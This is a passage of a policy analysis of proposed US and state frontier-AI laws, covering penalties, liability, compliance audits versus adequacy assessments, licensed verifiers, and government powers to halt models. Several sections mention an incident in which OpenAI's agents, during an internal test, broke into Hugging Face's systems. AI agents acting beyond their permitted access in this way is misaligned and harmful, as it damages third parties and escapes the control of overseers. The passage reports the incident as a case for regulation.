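In the September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations called for government-written standards. The groups range from Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies. Five individuals also signed, including Alex Bores, the New York Assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. The signatories also asked for mandatory independent evaluations before both internal use and release, and for a federal minimum that states would be free to exceed.

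The signatories complain that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow best practice or even their own commitments. That is a good argument for outside checks, but an auditor could provide those without the government setting any standard. Their better argument for an outside standard is that technology companies have repeatedly shown that they can't be trusted to set their own safety rules. An audit can't solve that problem, because even the most thorough audit of a weak framework will only confirm that the company did what little it promised. The letter says almost nothing about what the standards should contain, and opponents start their case from that omission.

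Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, made that case in a statement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, supporting the July FRONTIER Act. He said the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He would rather have competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom promotes independent verification, so it has an interest in that answer, but his premise is hard to dispute. A standard written in 2024 might have relied on tests that every leading model now passes or fails, and a company could comply with it while ignoring dangers discovered since.

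Government capacity is a related worry. The June draft's FAQ put CAISI's appropriation at $15 million a year and proposed $100 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, argues that a pre-release review requirement has force only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An agency that can barely keep up with testing will also struggle to write good standards.

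Supporters of the SAFE AI Act can reply that it leaves the details to an agency that can revise them, rather than writing them into statute. In a release from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". But revisions take time, because agencies usually have to consult the public and answer objections before they change a binding rule, and companies can sue over the result.

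Much of this disagreement shrinks if we separate standards for conduct from standards for models. Officials could already write decent rules on isolating test machines from the internet, protecting model weights from theft and ensuring that a person can stop a training run. An inspector can check whether a machine has a network connection without settling any deep question about AI. A rule of this kind, properly enforced, would have addressed the failure that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face. A standard for how dangerous a finished model may be is much harder to write because it depends on evaluations that can miss a model's capabilities. It makes sense to start with binding rules on conduct and rely on frameworks and outside judgment for the rest until evaluations improve.

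Public Knowledge has supported both camps. It signed the letter, but it had earlier backed the July FRONTIER Act, according to another release on Capitol Releases, even though that bill lets developers and private verifiers set most of the standards.

### What a violation costs

The strength of a duty depends on the consequences of breaking it. The maximum fines differ greatly when measured against the $20 billion annual revenue of the large hypothetical company in the coverage comparison.

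| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Share of the giant's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, final | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | 0.05%, then 0.15% |
| July FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 0.15% |
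| July FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 1.8% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 3% |

A single California fine wouldn't affect the decisions of a company that earns $1 million every 26 minutes. Whether a fine deters a violation depends on how much the company gains from the violation and how likely it is to get caught. If releasing a model a month early is worth $200 million and there is a 50% chance that anyone discovers the broken promise, the fine has to exceed $400 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 1/400 of that, so it is too small unless a court finds many separate violations.

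The July FRONTIER Act's daily fines are far more serious for lasting breaches, such as never publishing a framework. It's less clear how they would apply to a model released in breach of a framework. The government would argue that the violation continues until the company withdraws the model, and the company would argue that it happened once, on the day of release. The fine could be $1 million or several hundred million, depending on which interpretation is accepted. It is also unclear whether the November revision keeps this penalty.

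Flat fines burden smaller companies most. A year of maximum daily fines would exceed the invented challenger's annual revenue of $320 million. A single day's fine would take a quarter of the research lab's $4 million revenue, although its investors' billions would make that easy to pay. SB 1047 instead tied maximum fines to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, it allowed fines of up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for repeat violations. On a $1 billion training run, the limits would be $100 million and $300 million.

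Besides fines, the July FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to comply. Large developers may fear that more than fines, because an order to carry out a promised test before a model can stay on the market could cost them much more than $1 million a day. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties too, but their announcement gives no amounts.

### Liability for harm

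People harmed by AI systems can also sue, and Congress has been considering how easy that should be. The June draft would have preserved existing remedies, including product liability claims, according to the FAQ from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. A House Democrat's October draft went further and aimed to make it easier to recover damages from developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

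The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description well. In an ordinary negligence case, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI was careless in setting up its test. Under the proposed act, it might only have to show that OpenAI's agents did the damage and that OpenAI hadn't intended it, depending on how the final text treats fault.

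Liability avoids the problem of vague promises, because a victim's losses don't depend on how the company worded its framework. It also means officials don't have to predict every danger. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules, would give a developer's other obligations consequences. It adds that OpenAI's blueprint offers only one principle on liability and leaves others to write a workable standard.

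For the largest disasters, though, liability deters too little. A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $1 trillion in damage. If it had a 1% chance of causing that damage, its expected loss would be at most $5 billion, while the expected harm to everyone else would be $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow that difference, but only if an insurer could cover such a loss and estimate its probability. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker, especially if the attacker ran a stolen or downloaded copy.

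## Who checks the developer's claims

A fine or a lawsuit depends on someone finding out what the developer did, and most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. Several of these laws and bills therefore bring in outsiders. They can conduct a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, or an adequacy assessment, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

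### A perfect record on a poor framework

Suppose an invented developer publishes a framework with three promises about biological weapons:

- before each release, staff will put 50 multiple-choice biology questions to the model;
- if the model answers more than 45 correctly, two senior managers will discuss the result;
- the company will keep a note of the discussion.

Its next model answers 48 correctly. The managers talk for twenty minutes, decide to release the model and file a note.

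The following spring, an auditor confirms from the logs that staff tested the version the company released, recalculates the score, reads the note and interviews both managers. Everything matches the framework, so the auditor correctly reports full compliance.

An assessor with the same records would ask whether multiple-choice questions can show that a model is able to guide a beginner through laboratory work. To test this, the assessor gives beginners a harmless practice task, and those using the model complete 40% more steps than those with only web search. The assessor then finds that the framework requires only a conversation when a model has this ability. The assessor's report would describe a serious weakness and recommend a better test, along with safeguards that must work before release.

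Conversely, a developer with a demanding framework might skip one of twelve promised tests on a model too weak to be dangerous. The auditor would have to report the omission, while the assessor might have no concerns.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the audit to glancing at a student's essay to see whether it answers the question, and the assessment to judging whether the argument is sound. The audit is cheaper. Two competent auditors should usually agree, but two competent assessors may disagree because they also have to judge how much risk is acceptable. A clean audit can still mislead, because the invented developer could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had found no violations, and many readers would take this to mean that the model was safe.

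### How the July FRONTIER Act divides the work

The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires both checks, but only the largest companies need the harder one.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Who does it | Any competent third party | An independent verification organization with a federal licence |
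| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |
| Limits on financial ties | In the bill itself | Left to regulations |

The U.S. House text would require a large developer to hire its auditor within a year of enactment or within 90 days of becoming large, whichever is later. The same deadline applies to publishing the framework, so the first auditor might start work on a framework that is only a day old.

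Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but needs no licence.

The developer must provide all the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security, it may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions are understandable for a document describing how to defeat a safeguard, but if the developer applied them to every record, the auditor would have to rely on memory to analyze months of test logs.

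The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess whether someone senior has the authority to enforce the framework. The word "substantially" lets an auditor overlook trivial lapses, but a developer can also use it to argue that a more serious lapse still counts as compliance.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

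An applicant for a verifier's licence first submits a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan describes the applicant's tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe fixes, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise.

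The developer then chooses and hires a verifier. The verifier examines the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, for internal use as well as public release. It has the same broad access as an auditor, but the developer's security rules must be "narrowly tailored". The verifier must describe in its report any material limits on its access.

Because the report goes to the government and the developer simultaneously, the developer can't negotiate the wording before officials see it. If the verifier delivers a report on 1 March, the rest of the cycle runs as follows:

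- by 15 March, the developer tells the verifier how it will carry out the recommended fixes;
- within seven days of getting that reply, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough;
- by 31 March, the developer sends that opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Officials who think the redactions go too far can ask the Under Secretary to review them against the original. The verifier must report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because a model has shown a new ability. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, whether to follow up an incident or to see if someone else reaches the same findings.

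The checks would start slowly. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would have been due by the end of June. If the first verifier had been licensed six months later, very large developers would have had until about the start of 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not have arrived until the middle of that year. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. A single licence would set the hiring deadline for every very large developer, even if that verifier had room for only one client.

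### Keeping verifiers honest

The Under Secretary's rules must address conflicts of interest. Verifiers would have to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The bill itself doesn't repeat the auditors' ban on result-based pay, a strange omission given that the verifier has the more influential job. It also doesn't limit how long a verifier may keep the same client or stop its staff from moving to that client afterwards.

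The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on any of these findings:

- the verifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change compromised its independence from the industry;
- a model it verified lacked acceptable safeguards;
- its methods became obsolete;
- it broke its other duties under the act.

A verifier does not lose its licence over inadequate safeguards if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This exception gives verifiers a reason to be strict, perhaps too strict, since a verifier that warns about everything is hard to blame. Commercial pressure encourages leniency, because a lenient verifier is attractive to developers every time a contract comes up for renewal. The verifier's licence is at risk only after officials notice a failure,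 and most inadequate safeguards will never cause a visible disaster.

Victims would have little legal recourse against a careless verifier. The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, under a definition borrowed from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency countermeasures. A verifier whose sloppy assessment led to $5 billion in property damage would owe no damages. The fines in this part of the bill apply only to developers.

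The immunity has a practical basis, since no small nonprofit could insure itself against a $1 trillion claim and hardly anyone would apply for a licence without protection. But it is hard to reconcile with Fathom's argument, in the endorsements on Capitol Releases, that verifiers should answer for real-world outcomes. Under the July text, the main form of accountability is losing a licence.

The November revision still relies on independent verification organizations, but it is unclear whether these rules on access, licences and immunity survive in it.

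### Who does the checking elsewhere

| Text | Outside check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None required; large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | |
| Final RAISE Act | Apparently none required | |
| SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Private auditor |
| MONITOR Act | Verification as part of a licensing system for models | Independent verification organizations |
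| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal use and before release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws that clearly requires audits. The auditors check compliance, so the hypothetical developer with the 50 questions would pass. New York's final RAISE Act seems to let developers decide whether to use outside assessors.

The three federal proposals of late 2026 all go beyond compliance, but they differ on who would do the evaluations. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators in the companies, while MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act leave evaluations to private organizations. Representative Maloy says in the statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs that the SAFE AI Act would bring in "an outside set of eyes".

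Resident evaluators can watch a test while it runs, hear what worries the engineers and notice when a team stops writing things down, while visitors mostly see what the company has kept. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, examining a period OpenAI had chosen. A resident evaluator who had been there since the spring might have known which other weeks to ask about. But residents can grow too close to the company, which is why US bank regulators rotate the examiners they station in large banks.

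Anthropic wanted lighter rules and had been circulating a draft federal bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the anger the draft caused among safety advocates. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. This would make it easier to find enough evaluators, but officials would have no licence to revoke if one did bad work.

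### Voluntary checks in autumn 2026

Some companies have given outside evaluators access without waiting for Congress to require it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access much like an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

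OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are better than what outside researchers usually get, and METR's freedom from a veto at Anthropic is especially valuable. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't legally turn them away. A company can presumably decline to invite its evaluators back, and both sides know this while the evaluators are writing their reports. An agreed scope is a similar weakness, because a completely candid report can still leave out a more dangerous project that falls outside the scope.

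On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord that included independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The White House's Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December it agreed dates with the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

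Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives the dates from a statement that the White House posted on X:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
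| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check on compliance |

No law requires companies to meet these deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. A company that missed a deadline would break a promise to the president and might face political trouble, but it would not break the law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

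The companies have committed to hiring auditors, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the dates is also awkward, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards to audit. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so even a thorough audit would have the same limits as the one in the invented example.

Two weeks before the accord, ARI and its fellow signatories complained in their letter to the Senate that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". That objection applies to everything in this group, though rather less to METR's position at Anthropic than to the accord.

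### Private verifiers or government staff

King makes the fullest case for private verifiers. He calls the July FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far because it leaves technical judgments to specialists, who can change their methods without waiting for Congress. A market would attract former AI company engineers, insurance experts and people from government safety institutes. Verifiers would compete on reputation and price, and the Commerce Department could revoke their licences for biased or shoddy work. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

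His account of competition leaves out the main worry, which is that developers may not want a demanding verifier. He is surely right that they don't want a slow, incompetent or expensive one. The recruits he has in mind would often own shares in a former employer. The threat to revoke a licence also weakens when there are few verifiers, because removing one could leave several developers with nobody to assess them. In accounting, only four firms were left to audit nearly all large American companies after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, and officials became wary of doing anything that might bring down another.

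King would also require assessment of any lab that meets either the spending or the revenue threshold, so that a heavily funded lab without revenue would no longer be exempt.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. In Gujarat, India, pollution auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team re-measure some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

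The lesson won't transfer perfectly, because a second team can re-measure smoke from a chimney but may disagree in good faith with the first about whether a safeguard is adequate. Even so, the July FRONTIER Act has only one of the three features the researchers combined, the Under Secretary's power to order a repeat assessment. It could add the other two fairly easily by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

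Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government do the first checks instead. The group argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that this is necessary because an independent private market for these checks doesn't exist yet and will take time to develop. The government could gradually hand over the work if a healthy market appeared. Private assurers would still need government approval, and officials would always keep the authority to act if those assurers failed.

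The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) supports part of this argument in its critique of OpenAI's proposals. It points out that a system of private assessors would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent.

The small number of developers makes the government option look affordable. If checking each of five developers took 20 full-time specialists, at a total cost of $500,000 per specialist per year, the government would spend $50 million a year. That is more than three times CAISI's $15 million appropriation but half of what the June draft proposed for the agency. Hiring would be harder than finding the money. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, so Congress would probably have to allow higher pay.

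CAISI would need more than staff. King notes that it has no legal authority to regulate, and he would rather have it develop shared test methods while other officials handle licensing. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft would have written the centre into statute, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. That would give it a firmer legal basis but also a political boss, and an administration eager for American companies to win might not welcome bad news about their models. Private verifiers would still face some of this pressure, since the Commerce Department would also control their licences.

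ARI has the stronger argument about where to begin. There are few specialist organisations and they are already stretched, as METR's involvement with both Anthropic and OpenAI suggests, and a market with about five customers may never become very competitive. But a government team that does all the work itself could stop a private market from forming, because nobody will build a business to compete with free inspections. Government could avoid this by choosing particular tests and paying organisations such as METR or Apollo Research to run them. Those organisations would then no longer depend on the developer for their next contract.

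## Government power to approve, correct or stop a model

An outside assessor can find that a model is dangerous, but someone else needs the legal power to act on that finding. The proposals contain three such powers. An approval requirement, or licence, bars a developer from releasing a model until an official agrees. A corrective order requires the developer to fix a particular fault. A halt order suspends a model's development, use or release, usually in an emergency.

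If a developer needs approval, its model stays off the market until officials grant it, whereas if officials can only issue halt orders, the model keeps running unless they issue one.

### Approval before release

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Independent verification organizations would do the evaluations. It is unclear how long the regulator would have to decide or how a developer could appeal a refusal.

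The review deadline matters more for AI models than for most licensed products. US regulators usually take most of a year to review a new drug, which may then sell for decades. Leading AI developers replace their models every few months, so a review that long could end after the model has been replaced.

Approval before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because a government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. But a licence to release a model does not cover its use inside the company. For example, it would not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

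The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, seems to require less than licensing would, though it looks similar. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Releasing a model without complying, even as a free download, would cost at least $1 million a day.

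The bill would require developers to take part in the tests before releasing a model, but not to pass them. A developer could apparently hand over everything, receive an alarming risk report and release the model anyway. The tests are meant to gather evidence for a later decision. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. The Secretary would also have to develop options as drastic as nationalisation in case superintelligence looked likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

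The Senate draft of September 2026 fell between licensing and a power to halt models. According to Stan, officials could have blocked the release of certain models they judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. Negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

### Orders to correct a fault

The EU has the most developed corrective power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model, either directly or through independent experts. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider reduce the risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks the Act's revenue-based fines.

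The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers. The Act sets no overall deadline for this dialogue, so the process suits a persistent fault better than an emergency. Providers can challenge decisions in the EU's courts, but a challenge doesn't automatically suspend the decision. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, but it has no power to approve models before release.

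The July version of the FRONTIER Act is weakest here. A licensed verifier recommends fixes and judges the developer's response, but no official has a clear power to order the fixes. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), of the legal think tank LawAI, noticed the same problem in the June draft. He thought the agency might be able to fill the gap by regulation, but he wanted the power in the statute because courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

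Suppose a verifier finds that thieves could copy a model's weights from a badly protected backup server. The repair would take a week, but the developer says it will wait until next year. Under the July text, the verifier can call that response inadequate but can't make the developer act sooner. The government could require the repair only through an emergency order, and only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act's binding standards could cover a fault like this.

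### Emergency halt orders

The July FRONTIER Act gives this power to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives text creates two kinds of order.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A preliminary determination that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding with facts and reasons, plus a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods for one |
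| Warning to the developer | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | A provisional order must already be in effect |
| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Who learns of it | Congress, within three days | Congress, within three days, and the public, with redactions |
| Appeal | A hearing at the Commerce Department; in court, only constitutional claims | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. |

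If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requested one on the last day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April unless a final order had replaced it. A judge might therefore not examine the evidence until more than six weeks after the shutdown.

The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is broader than it sounds. It means a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster at some point next year, no disaster would be imminent, but the risk would arguably be present today. A Secretary who read the definition that way could halt many models that most people wouldn't consider an emergency.

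The Secretary could also issue a narrower order that blocks only certain users or uses, or bans a model's use until the developer adds a specified safeguard. The order must describe any correction that would remove the danger, and the Secretary must lift it once the danger has gone. It would also cover altered versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. That would partly close the distillation gap in the computing thresholds, but the order wouldn't bind a competitor that had built its model independently.

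Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day. The hypothetical large company in the coverage comparison earns about $55 million a day, so it might prefer paying to complying. Its executives would probably still comply, because anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The November revision of the FRONTIER Act keeps a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. It is unclear whether the revision also keeps the deadlines, hearings and limits on court review from the July version.

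The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes them as "targeted" and meant for a "serious and immediate danger". The office promises due process but doesn't say what that would involve. Most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months later. If the bill became law in July 2027, the Secretary could halt a model that summer, but the evaluators who could identify which models to halt might not be in place until January 2029.

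A halt order also works only if the developer can stop every copy of the model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would require companies to build in a way to shut a model down and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order its use in certain emergencies. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar requirement.

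### The export controls on Fable

The government has already stopped a frontier model without any of these powers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic says it had released the model for general use three days earlier. Bullock writes that the order in practice forced the company to withdraw Fable from everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Officials were reacting to a vulnerability whose seriousness people still dispute. Anthropic has since released later Fable models.

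Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what happened before and after the order. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In August, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models and kept it secret.

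The centre-left think tank concludes that the United States now has de facto licensing. OpenAI probably considered that it might get the same treatment as Anthropic, though nobody has shown that it feared this.

Bullock argues for a statute whether or not the Fable decision was right, because the government was caught by surprise and used powers that nobody had designed for AI. He calls those powers potentially legally questionable and points out that Anthropic got no due process. The export control statute makes this worse by exempting most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action.

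The July FRONTIER Act would have improved on this by requiring the Secretary to state the basis for the order, inform Congress within three days and give Anthropic a hearing if it asked for one. But the company still couldn't have disputed the facts in court until a final order replaced the provisional one. The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days. If a provisional order ended that quickly and no final order followed, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds.

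To prevent improvised action, the July text also makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to get around this by giving another reason, such as keeping hacking tools from foreign rivals. The clause would then work only if a judge were willing to question whether the stated reason was the real one.

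### The draft bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026) describes the bill in detail and strongly criticises it in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

The Commerce Department couldn't block a model on its own authority. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The test would be imminent catastrophic risk, according to Stanciuc's report for The Next Web. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

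Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first, and a court can overturn a final order only if it is unlawful or unreasonable. If equally respected experts were evenly split on whether a model is dangerous, the Secretary could side with those who think it is, and the order would probably stand. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to decide which experts were right. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the government would presumably lose and the model would stay available.

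Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court must consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it alone. The objection is partly unfair, since a judge who has found an imminent catastrophic risk has already considered the second harm. But the list of factors could still bias the final decision against blocking, and adding a clause that requires the court to consider both harms would fix this.

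Calvin also argued that a court order blocking or restricting a frontier model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law. Like the July FRONTIER Act, the draft would displace state laws on frontier AI. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. At present, a state attorney general could ask a court to stop a dangerous activity as a public nuisance, although nobody knows whether that would work against a frontier model. The draft would replace this option with a federal one that is difficult to use.

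Calvin is probably right about the states. His claim is weaker if it also covers the federal government, which now has no power designed specifically to halt a model and would gain one.

Other critics thought the draft was too rigid. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state rules should at least create federal ones that can evolve. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

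Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms, but this was not a promise to change the court test.

Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious administration. The fear is understandable, since the Defense Department was also fighting in court to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The draft's court test would protect developers against political abuse better than the July FRONTIER Act does, but it would slow the government's response in an emergency.

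### Disclosure without the power to act

The argument for giving government these powers is that disclosure alone doesn't take a dangerous model off the market. Suppose a verifier reports that a model already on sale can guide beginners through making a dangerous pathogen. If nobody has the power to stop the model, the company can keep selling it despite the report. The government can fine the company only if it has broken a rule, and a private lawsuit normally requires someone who has been hurt.

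Schiff's position moved in this direction during the autumn. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks. The bill he introduced less than three months later also lets the government refuse a release. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* draws a similar distinction, calling the July FRONTIER Act a "visibility bill" with "a big stick attached".

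Disclosure can be useful even if the government has no power to approve, correct or stop a model. The developer may withdraw the model voluntarily, customers may leave, and health authorities can prepare. But these responses are slow or depend on the company's goodwill. The argument that disclosure is pointless without government power is convincing when a danger is severe and urgent and the developer denies it.

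Officials also need timely disclosure to use their powers well. They had plenty of power over Fable in June, but they seem to have learned of the problem too late to use it carefully.

### Error, abuse, delay and competition

Officials will sometimes stop safe models. Suppose developers release 40 frontier models a year and one of them is dangerous. Suppose also that evaluators flag a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. On average, they would flag 0.9 dangerous models and 3.9 safe ones each year. If officials stopped every flagged model, about four out of five of those decisions would be mistakes.

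A 45-day halt on everything the giant sells would cost it about $2.5 billion in revenue, and its customers might lose more. But counting only the giant's loss, the halt would be worth it if it removed a 1 in 400 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. This argument has limits, because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can use it to justify halting almost anything. Narrow orders are a better answer. An official worried about hacking could restrict the model's use for hacking to vetted security teams and leave its other uses available.

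The most serious objection is that these powers could be abused for political ends, particularly if they are secret or informal. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other's. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The center still believes government may need a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

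The July FRONTIER Act meets only some of these conditions. The Secretary serves at the president's pleasure and chooses the officer who hears the company's complaint. Provisional orders needn't be public. A 45-day order is long enough to ruin a product launch, though the Secretary can't repeat it on the same facts.

US banking law offers a good compromise. A regulator can issue a temporary order that binds a bank immediately, and the bank has ten days to ask a federal court to set it aside. A similar rule for AI would let officials act within hours and let the company challenge the order before a judge within days. This rule would suit emergencies better than Anthropic's court-first procedure and protect companies better than the July FRONTIER Act.

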